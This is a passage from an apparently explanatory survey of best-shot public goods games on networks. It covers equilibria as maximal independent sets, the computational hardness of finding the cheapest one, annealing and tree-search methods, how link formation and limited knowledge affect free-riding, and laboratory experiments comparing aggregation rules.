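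If the players have different benefits and costs, each contributor gives their own stand-alone level. Each free-rider needs a neighbour who gives at least the free-rider's critical level, so some maximal independent sets are no longer equilibria. At least one always is, and it can be built as before by choosing, at each step, the remaining player with the highest stand-alone level.

### A second contributing neighbour adds nothing

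In every best-shot equilibrium with identical players, everyone enjoys exactly the stand-alone level, even a free-rider with several contributing neighbours. With the stand-alone level set to 1, the group's total payoff is

n × b(1) − c × (number of contributors)

So the best equilibrium for the group is the one with the fewest contributors. This need not be true under summation, where a free-rider benefits from each contributing neighbour. In a ring of six, either two opposite players or three alternate players can contribute in equilibrium. With b(X) = 2√X and c = 1, the total payoffs are as follows.

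| Contributors in a ring of six | Summation | Best-shot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two opposite players | 10.0 | 10 |
| Three alternate players | 11.5 | 9 |

With two contributors, each free-rider has one contributing neighbour, so the rule makes no difference. With three contributors, each of the three free-riders has two contributing neighbours. The second unit is worth nothing to them under best-shot, but under summation it is worth 0.83 to each, which more than covers the extra contributor's cost.

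Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, prove that under summation at least one specialised equilibrium always has the largest total contribution. An equilibrium with sharing may have the smallest. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, no equilibrium has a smaller total than equal sharing. Replacing summation with best-shot therefore never removes the highest equilibrium total, but it can remove the lowest. In the ring of four, the lowest total rises from 4/3 to 2.

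### Every equilibrium survives small disturbances

Under summation, the star's equilibrium in which only the centre contributes is unstable, because every leaf makes up for a small cut by the centre. Under best-shot, if the centre's contribution falls to 0.99, a leaf would have to contribute a whole unit to restore the level to 1, so it contributes nothing and the centre returns to 1.

The equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who alone changed their action would be worse off. Under best-shot, a leaf that gives 0.01 while the centre gives 1 loses the full cost of 0.01. Under summation, it would lose only about 0.000025, because the extra amount is worth almost what it costs.

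Ghosh and Kundu prove that every pure equilibrium of the divisible best-shot game with identical players is stable. In the example, if each player's contribution changes by less than ¼, the players' best responses return them to the equilibrium in one step. Stability therefore cannot narrow down the equilibria here, as it did under summation.

### How many equilibria there are

Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2011), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, counted the equilibria of the indivisible game on two networks of 20 players by checking all roughly one million combinations of actions. One network is regular, with four neighbours for every player, and the other is scale-free, with the same average but a few players who have many more.

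| Number of contributors | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equilibria, regular network | 2 | 25 | 58 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| Equilibria, scale-free network | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 48 |

The highest-cost equilibrium costs twice as much as the lowest-cost one in the regular network and three times as much in the scale-free network. Each contributor in the regular network can supply at most five players, including themselves, so serving all 20 players takes at least four contributors.

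In a star, the best-connected player contributes in the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, but in other networks well-connected players can free-ride in that equilibrium. In the scale-free network, Dall'Asta and colleagues found an equilibrium with four contributors in which a player with ten neighbours free-rides and two of the contributors have only three neighbours each.

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009), in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, cite a 1965 result by Moon and Moser that a network of n players has at most 3^(n/3) maximal independent sets. A network of separate triangles reaches this limit, because exactly one player contributes in each triangle and it can be any of the three. With 60 players, such a network has about 3.5 billion equilibria.

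### One equilibrium is easy to reach, the cheapest is hard to find

If players take turns choosing their best response, each moving once per round in any order, they reach an equilibrium within two rounds, whatever their initial choices. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games Using Distributed Computing* (Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof.

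After the first round, no two neighbours both contribute, because the one who moved second would have seen the other contributing and chosen to free-ride. In the second round, no contributor has a reason to stop, and anyone without a contributing neighbour starts contributing. The contributors then form a maximal independent set.

Taking turns matters because if two linked players are both contributing and keep responding at the same moment, they both stop, then both start again, and so on forever.

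Finding the equilibrium with the fewest contributors is NP-hard. A method that always found it quickly could also quickly solve every problem in a large class, known as NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem. To see why this problem is one of them, take a logic puzzle with several variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition is met if at least one of several statements holds, such as "A is true" or "B is false". The puzzle can be turned into a network:

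1. For each variable, create three players who are all linked to one another. One stands for "true", one for "false", and the third has no other links.
2. For each condition, create one player and link them to the statements that would meet it.

The third player in each triangle can get the good only from somebody in that triangle, so every equilibrium has at least one contributor per variable. It has exactly one per variable only if no condition's player contributes. In that case, each condition's player must be linked to a statement whose player contributes, so those statements together meet all the conditions. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives an equilibrium with exactly one contributor per variable. Finding the equilibrium with the fewest contributors is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

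Hirvonen and colleagues also study how good the quickly reached equilibria are. They construct very large networks in which every player has d neighbours. In the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the players contribute, and in the one with the most, half do. When d is large and players take turns from a random start, on average at most a fraction of about 2 ln(d)/d end up contributing. With 100 neighbours each, the fewest is about 1% of the players, the most is 50%, and taking turns leads to an average of at most about 9%.

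No other method can get the share of contributors below about ln(d)/d, or 5% in this case, if it stops before information has travelled far through the network. Each player's surroundings look the same as in another network where no solution has so few contributors, so a method that stops early must perform equally well on both.

Even the lowest-cost equilibrium can cost more than necessary. Suppose two linked players each have three further neighbours with no other links. If the two central players both contributed, everyone would have the good at a cost of 2c. But because they are linked, one of them would stop, and that player's three other neighbours would then have to contribute. The lowest-cost equilibrium therefore has four contributors and costs 4c. So the equilibrium with the fewest contributors is not always efficient in the indivisible game, although Ghosh and Kundu write that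 it is.

### A planner who cannot see the network

Suppose a planner in the indivisible game wants to reach an equilibrium with the fewest contributors, but can see only who is contributing, not who is linked to whom. Dall'Asta and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. Start from any equilibrium and count the contributors, M.
2. Pick a free-rider at random and pay them to contribute.
3. Let the others respond one at a time until nobody wants to change. The chosen player's contributing neighbours stop, and some of those neighbours' own neighbours, who have lost their supplier, start.
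4. Count the contributors again. If the new number, M′, is no higher than M, keep the new equilibrium. If it is higher, keep it with probability t^(−ε(M′ − M)), where t is the number of the current step and ε is a positive constant chosen in advance. Otherwise, use payments to restore the old equilibrium.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 3 always ends in an equilibrium and affects only players within two links of the chosen player. In that equilibrium, the chosen player has no contributing neighbours, so they would contribute even without being paid.

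In a star whose three leaves are contributing, the centre is the only free-rider, so the planner picks it and reaches the better equilibrium, where only the centre contributes, in one step. At the next step, the planner has to pick a leaf. The centre then stops contributing and the other two leaves start, which brings the number of contributors back to three. If ε is 0.2, the planner keeps this worse equilibrium with probability 0.76 at step 2, 0.40 at step 10 and 0.03 at step 10,000.

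The planner accepts some changes for the worse because it could otherwise get stuck at an equilibrium with more contributors than necessary, from which no single intervention leads to fewer. It accepts such changes less and less often, so the method is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal.

Dall'Asta and colleagues prove that any equilibrium can be reached from any other by a series of these interventions. The planner could pay the contributors in the desired equilibrium one at a time, and those already switched would have no reason to switch back. A 1984 theorem by Geman and Geman then guarantees that the procedure ends at an equilibrium with the fewest contributors, with probability 1 in the limit of infinite time, if

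ε < 1 / (number of equilibria × difference between the most and fewest contributors)

For the regular network of 20 players, this means an ε below 1/(128 × 4), or 1/512. After a million steps at that value, the planner would still accept 97% of the changes that add one contributor. The acceptance rate would fall to half only after about 10¹⁵⁴ steps. The planner would also have to know how small ε needs to be, which depends on the number of equilibria in a network the planner cannot see. Knowing only that there are 20 players, the planner could choose an ε of 1/28,000 to be safe, but the acceptance rate would then fall even more slowly.

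The guarantee also assumes that players respond only to what their neighbours are doing now. Someone who expected to be paid later might refuse to contribute in the meantime. If costs differ between players, the smallest set of contributors may not have the lowest total cost.

In practice, a planner would choose a larger ε and give up the guarantee. Dall'Asta and colleagues simulated this on 50 regular and 50 scale-free networks of 20 players. Even with ε 1,000 times the limit, at least half of the runs on regular networks reached the fewest possible contributors. The scale-free networks did worse, although about 6% of their equilibria were traps, compared with 28% in the regular networks. Traps in the regular networks had close to the fewest possible contributors, while those in the scale-free networks could have many more.

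### Which equilibria survive mistakes

Occasional mistakes can also move a group from one equilibrium to another without a planner. In *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game*, Boncinelli and Pin (2010) study which equilibria are stochastically stable, meaning that players would spend almost all their time in them if mistakes were very rare. They find that the answer depends on who makes the mistakes.

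In their example, five people commute to the same city. Ann and Eve do not know each other, but both are friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, who do not know one another. Each of them will accept a lift from a friend and will drive if no friend is driving. In one equilibrium Ann and Eve drive, and in the other Bob, Cindy and Dan do.

Suppose Ann and Eve are driving and Ann's car breaks down. Bob, Cindy and Dan can still travel with Eve, so none of them takes a car, and Ann waits for hers to be repaired. The group switches to the equilibrium in which Bob, Cindy and Dan drive only if Ann's and Eve's cars break down together. If each car fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, this has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The group switches back only if Bob's, Cindy's and Dan's cars all break down together, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The group therefore spends most of its time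 in the equilibrium with more cars on the road.

Boncinelli and Pin prove that, on every network, the stochastically stable equilibria are those with the most contributors if the only mistakes are contributors failing to contribute. While a contributor keeps contributing, none of their neighbours will start, so the contributor has no reason to stop. Moving from one equilibrium to another therefore requires a mistake by everyone who contributes in the first but not in the second. Moving to an equilibrium with fewer contributors takes more mistakes than moving back.

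If the only mistakes are free-riders contributing unnecessarily, every equilibrium is stochastically stable. One such mistake can lead to an equilibrium with more contributors or fewer. For example, if Bob drives by mistake, Ann and Eve can both stop driving, and Cindy and Dan then have to start.

When both kinds of mistake are possible, let a contributor fail to contribute with probability ε and a free-rider contribute by mistake with probability ε^m. If m is at most 1, all equilibria are stochastically stable. If m is at least the largest number of neighbours anyone has, only the equilibria with the most contributors are stochastically stable. Between these values, the result depends on the network. For the commuters, both equilibria are stochastically stable if m is at most 2, and only the one with three drivers is if m is greater than 2.

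It is more believable that a planned contribution fails, as when a car will not start, than that someone contributes unnecessarily, as when they drive to work after accepting a lift. But the general condition on m is strict. If each player has four neighbours and contributions fail 1% of the time, unnecessary contributions would have to be as rare as 1 in 100 million. The result is most convincing where contributing is hard to do by accident and depends on equipment or effort that can fail.

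### Searching with a computer

If the network is known, a program can search directly for an equilibrium with a low total cost of contributing. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2021) presents a program that builds a maximal independent set one contributor at a time, so every completed set is an equilibrium. Before each choice, the program tries many random ways of completing the set and favours the choices that have led to the best results.

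They tested this on networks of 15 to 100 players with c = ½. Everyone has the good in equilibrium, so the average payoff is 1 minus half the share of players who contribute. Their results imply the following average shares of contributors.

| Method | Scale-free | Random links | Small-world |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best responses from a random start | 62% | 27% | 44% |
| Choosing the best-connected player each time | 44% | 22% | 44% |
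| Simulated annealing | 41% | 19% | 37% |
| Tree search | 41% | 18% | 35% |

In a small-world network, where most links are local but a few connect distant players, simulated annealing comes close to tree search. The difference is larger when players have different costs. In that case, on networks with random links, the average payoff was 0.940 for tree search, 0.903 for annealing, and 0.912 for choosing the player with the lowest cost each time. Annealing does worse in this setting partly because its original rule counts contributors without considering their costs.

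Darvariu and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate the tree search. It achieved at least 99.5% of the search's average performance and was about a thousand times faster on the largest networks.

Di Gregorio, Ferrannini and Fissore (2025), in *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems*, propose representing the game on a quantum computer made of neutral atoms. Each atom is a player, and a player contributes when lasers raise its atom to a high-energy state. Two atoms that are close together cannot both be in that state, just as two neighbours do not both contribute in equilibrium. With suitable laser settings, the arrangement with the lowest energy has as many atoms as possible in the high-energy state, so it corresponds to an equilibrium with the most contributors.

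The group gives up the most in this equilibrium. Di Gregorio and colleagues value it for minimising free-riding, but under best-shot the extra contributors provide nothing the others lack. They simulated the method on two small networks, and in one of them all four equilibria had the same number of contributors. The most frequent outcomes were usually the intended equilibria.

The method also works only for networks that can be laid out on a flat surface so that two players are linked exactly when they are within a certain distance of each other. No player in such a network can have six neighbours who are all unlinked to one another, which excludes a star with six leaves. Larger networks also take longer to settle, and the atoms may lose their quantum state first.

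### Mixed equilibria

Darvariu and colleagues write that this game has no mixed equilibria, but it does under the payoffs they use. Two linked players face a two-person volunteer's dilemma, which has a mixed equilibrium where each contributes with probability 1 − c and expects a payoff of 1 − c from either choice. The mistake does not affect their comparison of search methods, which covers only pure equilibria.

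More generally, if everyone has k neighbours, there is a mixed equilibrium in which each player stays out with probability c^(1/k), as in a single group of k + 1. With four neighbours and c = ½, each player has a 42% chance of going without the good and an expected payoff of 0.5. The average payoff in the regular network's 128 pure equilibria is between 0.8 and 0.9.

The claim is correct for the summation model of Bramoullé and Kranton, which Darvariu and colleagues cite in support of it. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton explain that many games with continuous actions have no mixed equilibria because their payoffs are concave. Under summation, each further unit a player gives is worth less than the last, even when the player is unsure what the neighbours will do, so the player has a single best amount to give and no reason to randomise. The term can also mislead, because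 in 2009 Dall'Asta and colleagues used "mixed equilibria" for summation equilibria in which neighbours share the cost without randomising.

Making the good divisible does not remove mixed equilibria under best-shot. If a neighbour is giving 0.5, a player's first 0.5 units are wasted, but the next small amount is worth more than it costs, so the payoff is not concave. Take two linked players with b(X) = 2√X and c = 1, and let F(g) be the probability that the other player gives g or less. A little more than g raises the amount enjoyed only if the other player has given no more than g, so its expected value per unit is F(g)/√g. This equals the cost of 1 at every g between 0 and 1 if

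F(g) = √g

If both players randomise in this way, every contribution from 0 to 1 gives the same expected payoff. Each player contributes 1/3 of a unit on average and expects a payoff of 1, the same as from providing the good alone.

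## How new links and local knowledge affect free-riding

So far, the network has been fixed and the players have known all of it. Letting the network change raises the question of whether a group gains when two of its members become linked.

Bramoullé and Kranton point out that a new link gives the two people it connects access to each other's contributions, but also weakens their incentive to contribute. The second effect can outweigh the first, so a group may be better off with some links missing.

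### Linking two contributors

Take two separate stars, each with a centre and three leaves, and let the stand-alone level be 1. In the best equilibrium under either rule, the two centres contribute 1 each and the six leaves free-ride, so the total contribution is 2.

A link between the centres gives each access to the other's unit, so they cannot both keep giving 1. Under best-shot, one of them stops. Under summation, the leaves prevent the centres from sharing the work. If a centre gave only a, each of its three leaves would make up the missing 1 − a. The centre would then receive at least 3(1 − a), which is more than it lacks, and would stop contributing. At most one centre therefore contributes under either rule. The other centre's leaves have to provide for themselves, so the total is at least 4.

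If the good is indivisible and worth 1, everyone has it before and after. Under best-shot, the centre that stops contributing saves c, but its three leaves now pay c each, so the group's total payoff falls from 8 − 2c to at most 8 − 4c.

Under summation the contributions are the same, but the idle centre now enjoys 4 units, one from the other centre and three from its own leaves. The best equilibrium's total payoff changes by

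b(4) − b(1) − 2c

The change can be positive or negative, but it is always below c because each of the three extra units is worth less than c. With b(X) = 2√X and c = 1, it is zero. The rules differ because a best-shot player gains nothing from a second contributing neighbour, while under summation the idle centre benefits from all four.

The next table uses the same benefit and cost and varies the number of leaves.

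| Leaves on each star | Lowest total, before and after | Change in best total payoff, best-shot | Change in best total payoff, summation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 and 3 | −1 | +0.46 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 and 6 | −4 | −1.10 |

*Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006; final version 2010) uses the five-leaf case with an indivisible best-shot good. The total payoff falls from 12 − 2c to 12 − 6c, or to 12 − 10c if neither centre contributes.

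These comparisons assume that the players start in the best equilibrium, which for a star is unstable under summation but stable under best-shot. In the stable summation equilibrium all the leaves contribute, and linking the centres changes nothing because neither centre contributes. It is therefore more plausible under best-shot that a new link does harm.

### Most links do no harm under best-shot

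Ghosh and Kundu (2019), in *Best-shot network games with continuous action space*, show that adding a link can make the best equilibrium worse only if it joins two of that equilibrium's contributors. With any other new link, the old equilibrium still holds, because no two contributors are linked and every free-rider is still linked to a contributor.

For example, linking one contributing centre to a leaf of the other star changes nobody's contribution. The leaf now has two contributing neighbours, but it gains from the second only under summation.

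Even a link between two contributors can help. In a ring of four, two opposite players contribute. If they become linked, each has a link to everyone else, so one of them can stop contributing. Nobody else has to start, because the other two players are still linked to the remaining contributor. With the same benefit and cost, the best total payoff under best-shot rises from 6 to 7. Under summation it stays at 7.66, because the other two players can contribute instead, and the new link then joins two free-riders.

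### When people choose their links

Either centre has a reason to form the harmful link between them. Suppose a link costs its buyer k, which is less than the cost of contributing, c, and gives both ends access. A centre that expects the other to keep contributing can buy the link, stop contributing and save c − k. Its leaves are then worse off because they can no longer rely on its contribution.

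Suppose instead that everyone can buy links, the players start with none, and the rule is best-shot. Two people cannot both contribute in a pure equilibrium, because either would rather buy a link to the other. So one person contributes and everyone else buys a link to that person, which creates a star. This is also an equilibrium under summation, but if k is below c/2, there are other equilibria in which people split the contribution. For instance, two linked players can give half a unit each while everyone else buys links to both.

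Published models add differences between people and between links. In *Homophily and Specialization in Networks* (Allmis and Merlino, 2023), players with different tastes contribute to two local public goods and pay for links. In equilibrium, either several contributors each specialise in one good, or only two players contribute and do not specialise entirely. Raising the cost of links can increase or reduce welfare, because it changes who specialises.

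In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, Kinateder and Merlino let links vary in strength. The active players then form a core whose members are all linked to one another and a periphery whose members are linked to everyone in the core. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) lets groups of any size share a good, limits each group's capacity and each person's budget, and proves that a stable network exists.

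Links have a different role in *More connection, less community* (Langtry, 2025), where the public good reaches the whole community and links carry only news of who has contributed. People first choose how much time to spend in their community, which determines how many friends they can expect to have there. They then decide how much to contribute. The benefit depends on the average of everyone else's contributions, so the rule is summation divided by the number of other people. A contributor receives a reward if the news reaches somebody able to give one.

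Contributions in this model depend on whether news spreads widely. Let d be a person's number of links. Someone reached through a randomly chosen link has on average E(d²)/E(d) links, one of which leads back to where the news came from. News can therefore spread through a large part of the community if

E(d²)/E(d) − 1 > 1

If half the people have one link and half have two, the left side is 0.67 and the news dies out. If half have one and half have three, it is 1.5 and the news spreads. Above the threshold, everyone whose cost of contributing is less than the reward contributes. Below it, only people who find it costless or enjoyable do. A small loss of links can therefore cause a large fall in contributions, even though people differ in their costs.

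Langtry uses this to explain how new technology can harm a community. If the technology makes time spent elsewhere more rewarding, people withdraw and the network becomes sparser. Skilled workers gain the most from leaving, and those who remain lose the public good. Training more people to use the technology can also push the community below the threshold.

Links here bring rewards instead of a chance to free-ride, so more links raise contributions, the reverse of their effect in Bramoullé and Kranton's model. The aggregation rule has little to do with this result, because a person's own contribution does not affect the benefit they get from the good. On a given network, they would make the same choice if the benefit depended on the largest contribution.

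### Knowing only one's own number of links

In a star, either the centre or the leaves can contribute, but only if each player knows what the others will do. People often have to choose with less information. Someone deciding whether to get vaccinated may know roughly how many people they will meet, but not who those people will be or how many others each of them will meet.

Galeotti and colleagues study games in which each player knows only their own number of links and the general pattern of links in the population. They look for equilibria in which everyone with the same number of links follows the same strategy. This restriction excludes little in a large population where players with the same number of links face the same odds, because they would choose differently only if they were indifferent between the options.

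Take the indivisible best-shot good, worth 1 and costing c. Suppose a player has k neighbours, each of whom contributes with probability p, independently of the others. As in the volunteer's dilemma, contributing gives 1 − c for certain, and free-riding gives 1 unless all the others fail to contribute, which here has probability (1 − p)^k. The player therefore contributes if

(1 − p)^k > c

The left side falls as k rises, because a player with more neighbours is more likely to have one who contributes. Players with fewer links than some cut-off therefore contribute, those with more links free-ride, and those exactly at the cut-off may randomise.

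Let c = 0.5 and suppose that a neighbour is equally likely to have one, two or three links. If only players with one link contribute, the probability p that a neighbour contributes is 1/3. The probability that no neighbour contributes is then 0.67 for a player with one link, 0.44 with two and 0.30 with three. Only the first is above c, so only players with one link want to contribute, as assumed.

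No other cut-off is an equilibrium. If players with two links also contributed, p would be 2/3, and even a player with one link would prefer to free-ride. If nobody contributed, everyone would want to contribute. Raising the cut-off always makes neighbours more likely to contribute, which makes contributing less attractive, so players' expectations are correct at only one cut-off. Randomising does not add another equilibrium here.

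Limited knowledge removes many of the equilibria that exist under full information. Players cannot arrange for one well-connected person to contribute while that person's neighbours free-ride, because nobody knows whether they are that person's neighbour. In the equilibrium that remains, the well-connected players free-ride, which in a star is the worse outcome for the group.

Some people also inevitably go without the good, while some linked pairs both contribute. Neither happens in a pure equilibrium under full information. Suppose neighbours are equally likely to have one, two or three links. A person with three links is three times as likely to be somebody's neighbour as a person with one, so 6/11 of the population must have one link, 3/11 two and 2/11 three. Only people with one link contribute, which means 55% of the population do, although only a third of neighbours do. About 17% of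 the population go without the good.

Players with more links still do better, with expected payoffs of 0.50 for one link, 0.56 for two and 0.70 for three. Under best-shot or summation, an extra neighbour cannot make a player worse off, since the player could ignore the new neighbour and do as well as before.

### When neighbours' links are predictable

The single equilibrium depends on a player's own number of links revealing nothing about their neighbours' links. Suppose instead that people have either one link or three, and that 90% of each type's neighbours are of the other type. With c = 0.5, there are again two pure equilibria:

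- If only players with one link contribute, such a player has a 90% chance that their neighbour does not, so they contribute. A player with three links almost certainly has a contributing neighbour and free-rides.
- If only players with three links contribute, a player with one link has a 90% chance that their neighbour contributes, so they free-ride. A player with three links has a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of their neighbours contributes, so they contribute.

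Each type can predict the other well enough for the two to take separate roles, much as the centre and leaves do under full information. Feri and Pin (2020), in *Externalities Aggregation in Network Games*, find a similar pair of equilibria in a game where the sum of neighbours' actions matters and people mostly have neighbours of the other type.

Galeotti and colleagues find that when players know how many links each neighbour has, the prediction that players with more links contribute less no longer has to hold.

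### The same pattern under summation

Under summation with diminishing benefits, a player with more links expects a larger total from their neighbours, so contributing is worth less to them. Galeotti and colleagues prove that if neighbours' numbers of links are independent of one's own, contributions never rise with the number of links in any symmetric equilibrium. When each player contributes either one unit or nothing, there is also only one symmetric equilibrium. Laboratory experiments have tested these predictions.

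To compare the rules, we can use the earlier example, in which neighbours are equally likely to have one, two or three links and contributing costs 0.5. Under summation, we assume that the first unit a player enjoys is worth 1, the second 0.7, the third 0.4 and the fourth 0.1. If each neighbour contributes with probability p, a player with k neighbours expects kp units from them, so contributing is worth 1 − 0.3kp on average. In equilibrium, players with one or two links contribute, so p = 2/3.

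| Player's links | Expected value of contributing, best-shot (p = 1/3) | Expected value of contributing, summation (p = 2/3) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

More people contribute under summation because a player's own unit is still useful when a neighbour has also given one. If the second unit were worth much less, the cut-off would be closer to the best-shot cut-off.

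### Giving everyone more links

Adding links throughout the population has a more predictable effect here than adding one link to a known network. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate this with a best-shot good that costs 25/64, or about 0.39. At first, a neighbour is equally likely to have one link or two. Players with one link contribute and those with two free-ride, so the probability that a neighbour contributes is p = 1/2.

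Then everyone gains links, and a neighbour is equally likely to have two or three. If the old cut-off still applied, nobody would contribute. In the new equilibrium, players with two links contribute with probability 3/4 and those with three free-ride, so p falls to 3/8. A player with two links is then indifferent, because the chance that neither neighbour contributes is (5/8)² = 25/64.

The cut-off has risen from one link to two, but each neighbour is less likely to contribute. For a player with two links in both populations, the expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.61. The average payoff across the population still rises slightly, from 0.656 to 0.668, because more people have extra links. As with the two stars, wider access raises the average payoff while weaker incentives lower it, and here the effect of access is slightly larger.

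### Weakest-link goods

More links can raise contributions when the smallest contribution among a player's neighbours matters. In an example from Feri and Pin, a vaccinated person is safe at a cost of c, while an unvaccinated person is safe only if all their neighbours are vaccinated. A player gets vaccinated if

1 − c > p^k

The more neighbours a player has, the more likely at least one is unvaccinated. With c = 0.5 and neighbours again equally likely to have one, two or three links, the equilibrium is the reverse of the best-shot one. Players with two or three links get vaccinated and those with one link do not, so p = 2/3.

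This differs slightly from the weakest-link rule of the earlier sections, since a vaccinated person is safe whatever the neighbours do. Under the usual weakest-link rule, a player gets the benefit of 1 only if they and all their neighbours contribute, so contributing is worthwhile only if p^k, the probability that all k neighbours contribute, is at least c. A player with more neighbours therefore has less reason to contribute, because it is more likely that at least one of them won't. Limited knowledge does not produce a single equilibrium either, since everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria. With the same numbers there is also a third, in which players with one or two links contribute and those with three do so with probability 0.38.

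Feri and Pin conclude that observing whether well-connected people contribute more or less does not reveal whether contributions are substitutes or complements. Contributions fall with the number of links for a best-shot good, where they are substitutes, and can also fall for an ordinary weakest-link good, where they are complements. A policymaker would need to know how the contributions combine. If the benefit depends on the average of the neighbours' contributions, for instance, a player with more links expects the same average but with less uncertainty. Whether that player contributes more or less then depends on the curvature of the benefit function.

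Costs can reverse the pattern as well. Galeotti and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Strategic analysis in complex networks with local externalities*, multiply a player's effort by the efforts of all their neighbours, which makes efforts complements. A player who makes an effort e pays αe²/2. In a large random network where people have z links on average, the equilibrium in which connected players make an effort has a player with k links choosing

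e(k) = (1/α) × (1 + ln(α)/z)^k

The term in brackets is the average effort of a neighbour. If α is above 1, so is this average, and each extra neighbour therefore raises the expected product and the player's effort. If α is below 1, each extra neighbour lowers both. In a network where players average five links, a player with five links makes more effort than an isolated player at α = 1.4 (0.99 against 0.71), but less at α = 0.6 (0.97 against 1.67).

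## Laboratory evidence on contributions under each rule

Laboratory experiments test these predictions by paying people according to their payoffs in a game. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. They wanted to explain why people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suggested that many public goods may not follow summation. They expected the least free-riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot.

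When one player chose after seeing the other's contribution, the results strongly confirmed the predictions under all three rules. When the players chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they moved only partway towards the predicted outcomes.

### What moving first does

Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the payoffs of a best-shot game in which two players each choose one of five contributions, and the larger contribution determines the benefit both receive.

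| Contribution | Benefit to each player | Payoff to a lone contributor |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

If the first player gives nothing, the second should give the stand-alone level of $3.28. If the first player gives even $1.64, the second does better to free-ride. The first player should therefore give nothing, which earns the first player $3.70 and the second $0.42. These choices form the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point the game could reach. Levine writes that the subjects in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment more or less followed it.

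With these payoffs, however, the order of moves can hide the difference between best-shot and summation. Suppose players can give $0, $1.64 or $3.28, and the same benefits apply under each rule.

| Rule | Contributions when player 1 moves first | Payoffs | Pure equilibria when both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | $3.28 and $3.28 | $0.42 and $0.42 | Any equal contributions |
| Summation | $0 and $3.28 | $3.70 and $0.42 | One gives $3.28, or both give $1.64 |
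| Best-shot | $0 and $3.28 | $3.70 and $0.42 | One gives $3.28 |

Under summation, the players could share the cost and get $2.06 each. But a first player who contributes nothing can leave the whole cost to the second player, just as under best-shot. Free-riding by first players is therefore evidence about the effect of the order of moves as well as the effect of the rule.

### Whether players know each other's payoffs

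Harrison and Hirshleifer did not tell subjects the other player's payoffs. But subjects alternated between moving first and second, so they could work out that both players faced the same payoffs. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, removed this clue by keeping each subject in one role for all ten rounds. Subjects in one treatment knew that the other player had the same payoffs, while those in the other treatment knew only their own.

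Levine reports that with full information, first movers contributed nothing in the last eight rounds. With partial information, one player in most pairs still gave $3.28 and the other gave nothing, but in over half of those pairs the first mover was the contributor.

Experience may not correct this, because a first mover who gives $3.28 sees the other player give nothing and never learns that the other player would have contributed if the first mover had given nothing. In both treatments, usually only one player contributed, as best-shot predicts, but what the players knew affected which one it was.

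### Fairness and the ultimatum game

First movers with full information learned to play the best-shot equilibrium, even though it is very unequal. Proposers in the ultimatum game do not learn to play its equilibrium, which is also very unequal. In that game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. If both players cared only about money and offers had to be in steps of 5 cents, the proposer could keep $9.95.

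Levine reports results from the tenth round of an ultimatum experiment by Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir. Of 27 proposers, 13 offered half, and responders accepted all of these offers. Another 11 offered between $4.00 and $4.75, and responders rejected about a quarter of these offers. Three offered $3 or less, and responders rejected two of these offers.

First movers have very different incentives in the two games, even if second movers are equally willing to punish them, so the results don't show that people care about fairness in only one game. In the best-shot game, a first mover can guarantee only $0.42 by contributing. Giving nothing brings $3.70 if the second mover pays $3.28, so it earns more on average if second movers do this more than 11% of the time. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who keeps $7 and faces the two-thirds rejection rate above expects about $2.33, less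 than the $5 from an equal split. A selfish first mover should therefore give nothing in the best-shot game and offer half in the ultimatum game.

A first mover can split $10 equally without reducing the pair's total earnings. In the best-shot game, a first mover who pays $3.28 only reverses the inequality, and equal payoffs would require both players to pay for the same benefit. A second mover may therefore find a contribution of zero less unfair than a low offer. Concerns about fairness have more scope to affect contributions under summation, where two people can share the cost.

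### Choosing at the same time

When players in a best-shot game move simultaneously, each has to guess whether the other will contribute. With the five contributions above, the game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player gives nothing with probability 0.84, $1.64 with probability 0.10 and $3.28 with probability 0.06. In this equilibrium, nobody contributes 71% of the time, and both contribute 2.5% of the time.

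Both kinds of failure are costly, but failing to provide the good is far more common in this equilibrium because a free-rider gains much more than a contributor. The partial progress in Harrison and Hirshleifer's sealed-bid games shows how much the sequential results depended on the second player knowing the first player's choice.

Unequal endowments could help players who move simultaneously coordinate on who contributes. In theory, if the gap is large enough, only the richer player can be the contributor, as in the earlier example, and a smaller gap may still make the richer player the obvious choice. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren, and later Cherry, Cotten and Kroll, studied best-shot games with unequal endowments.

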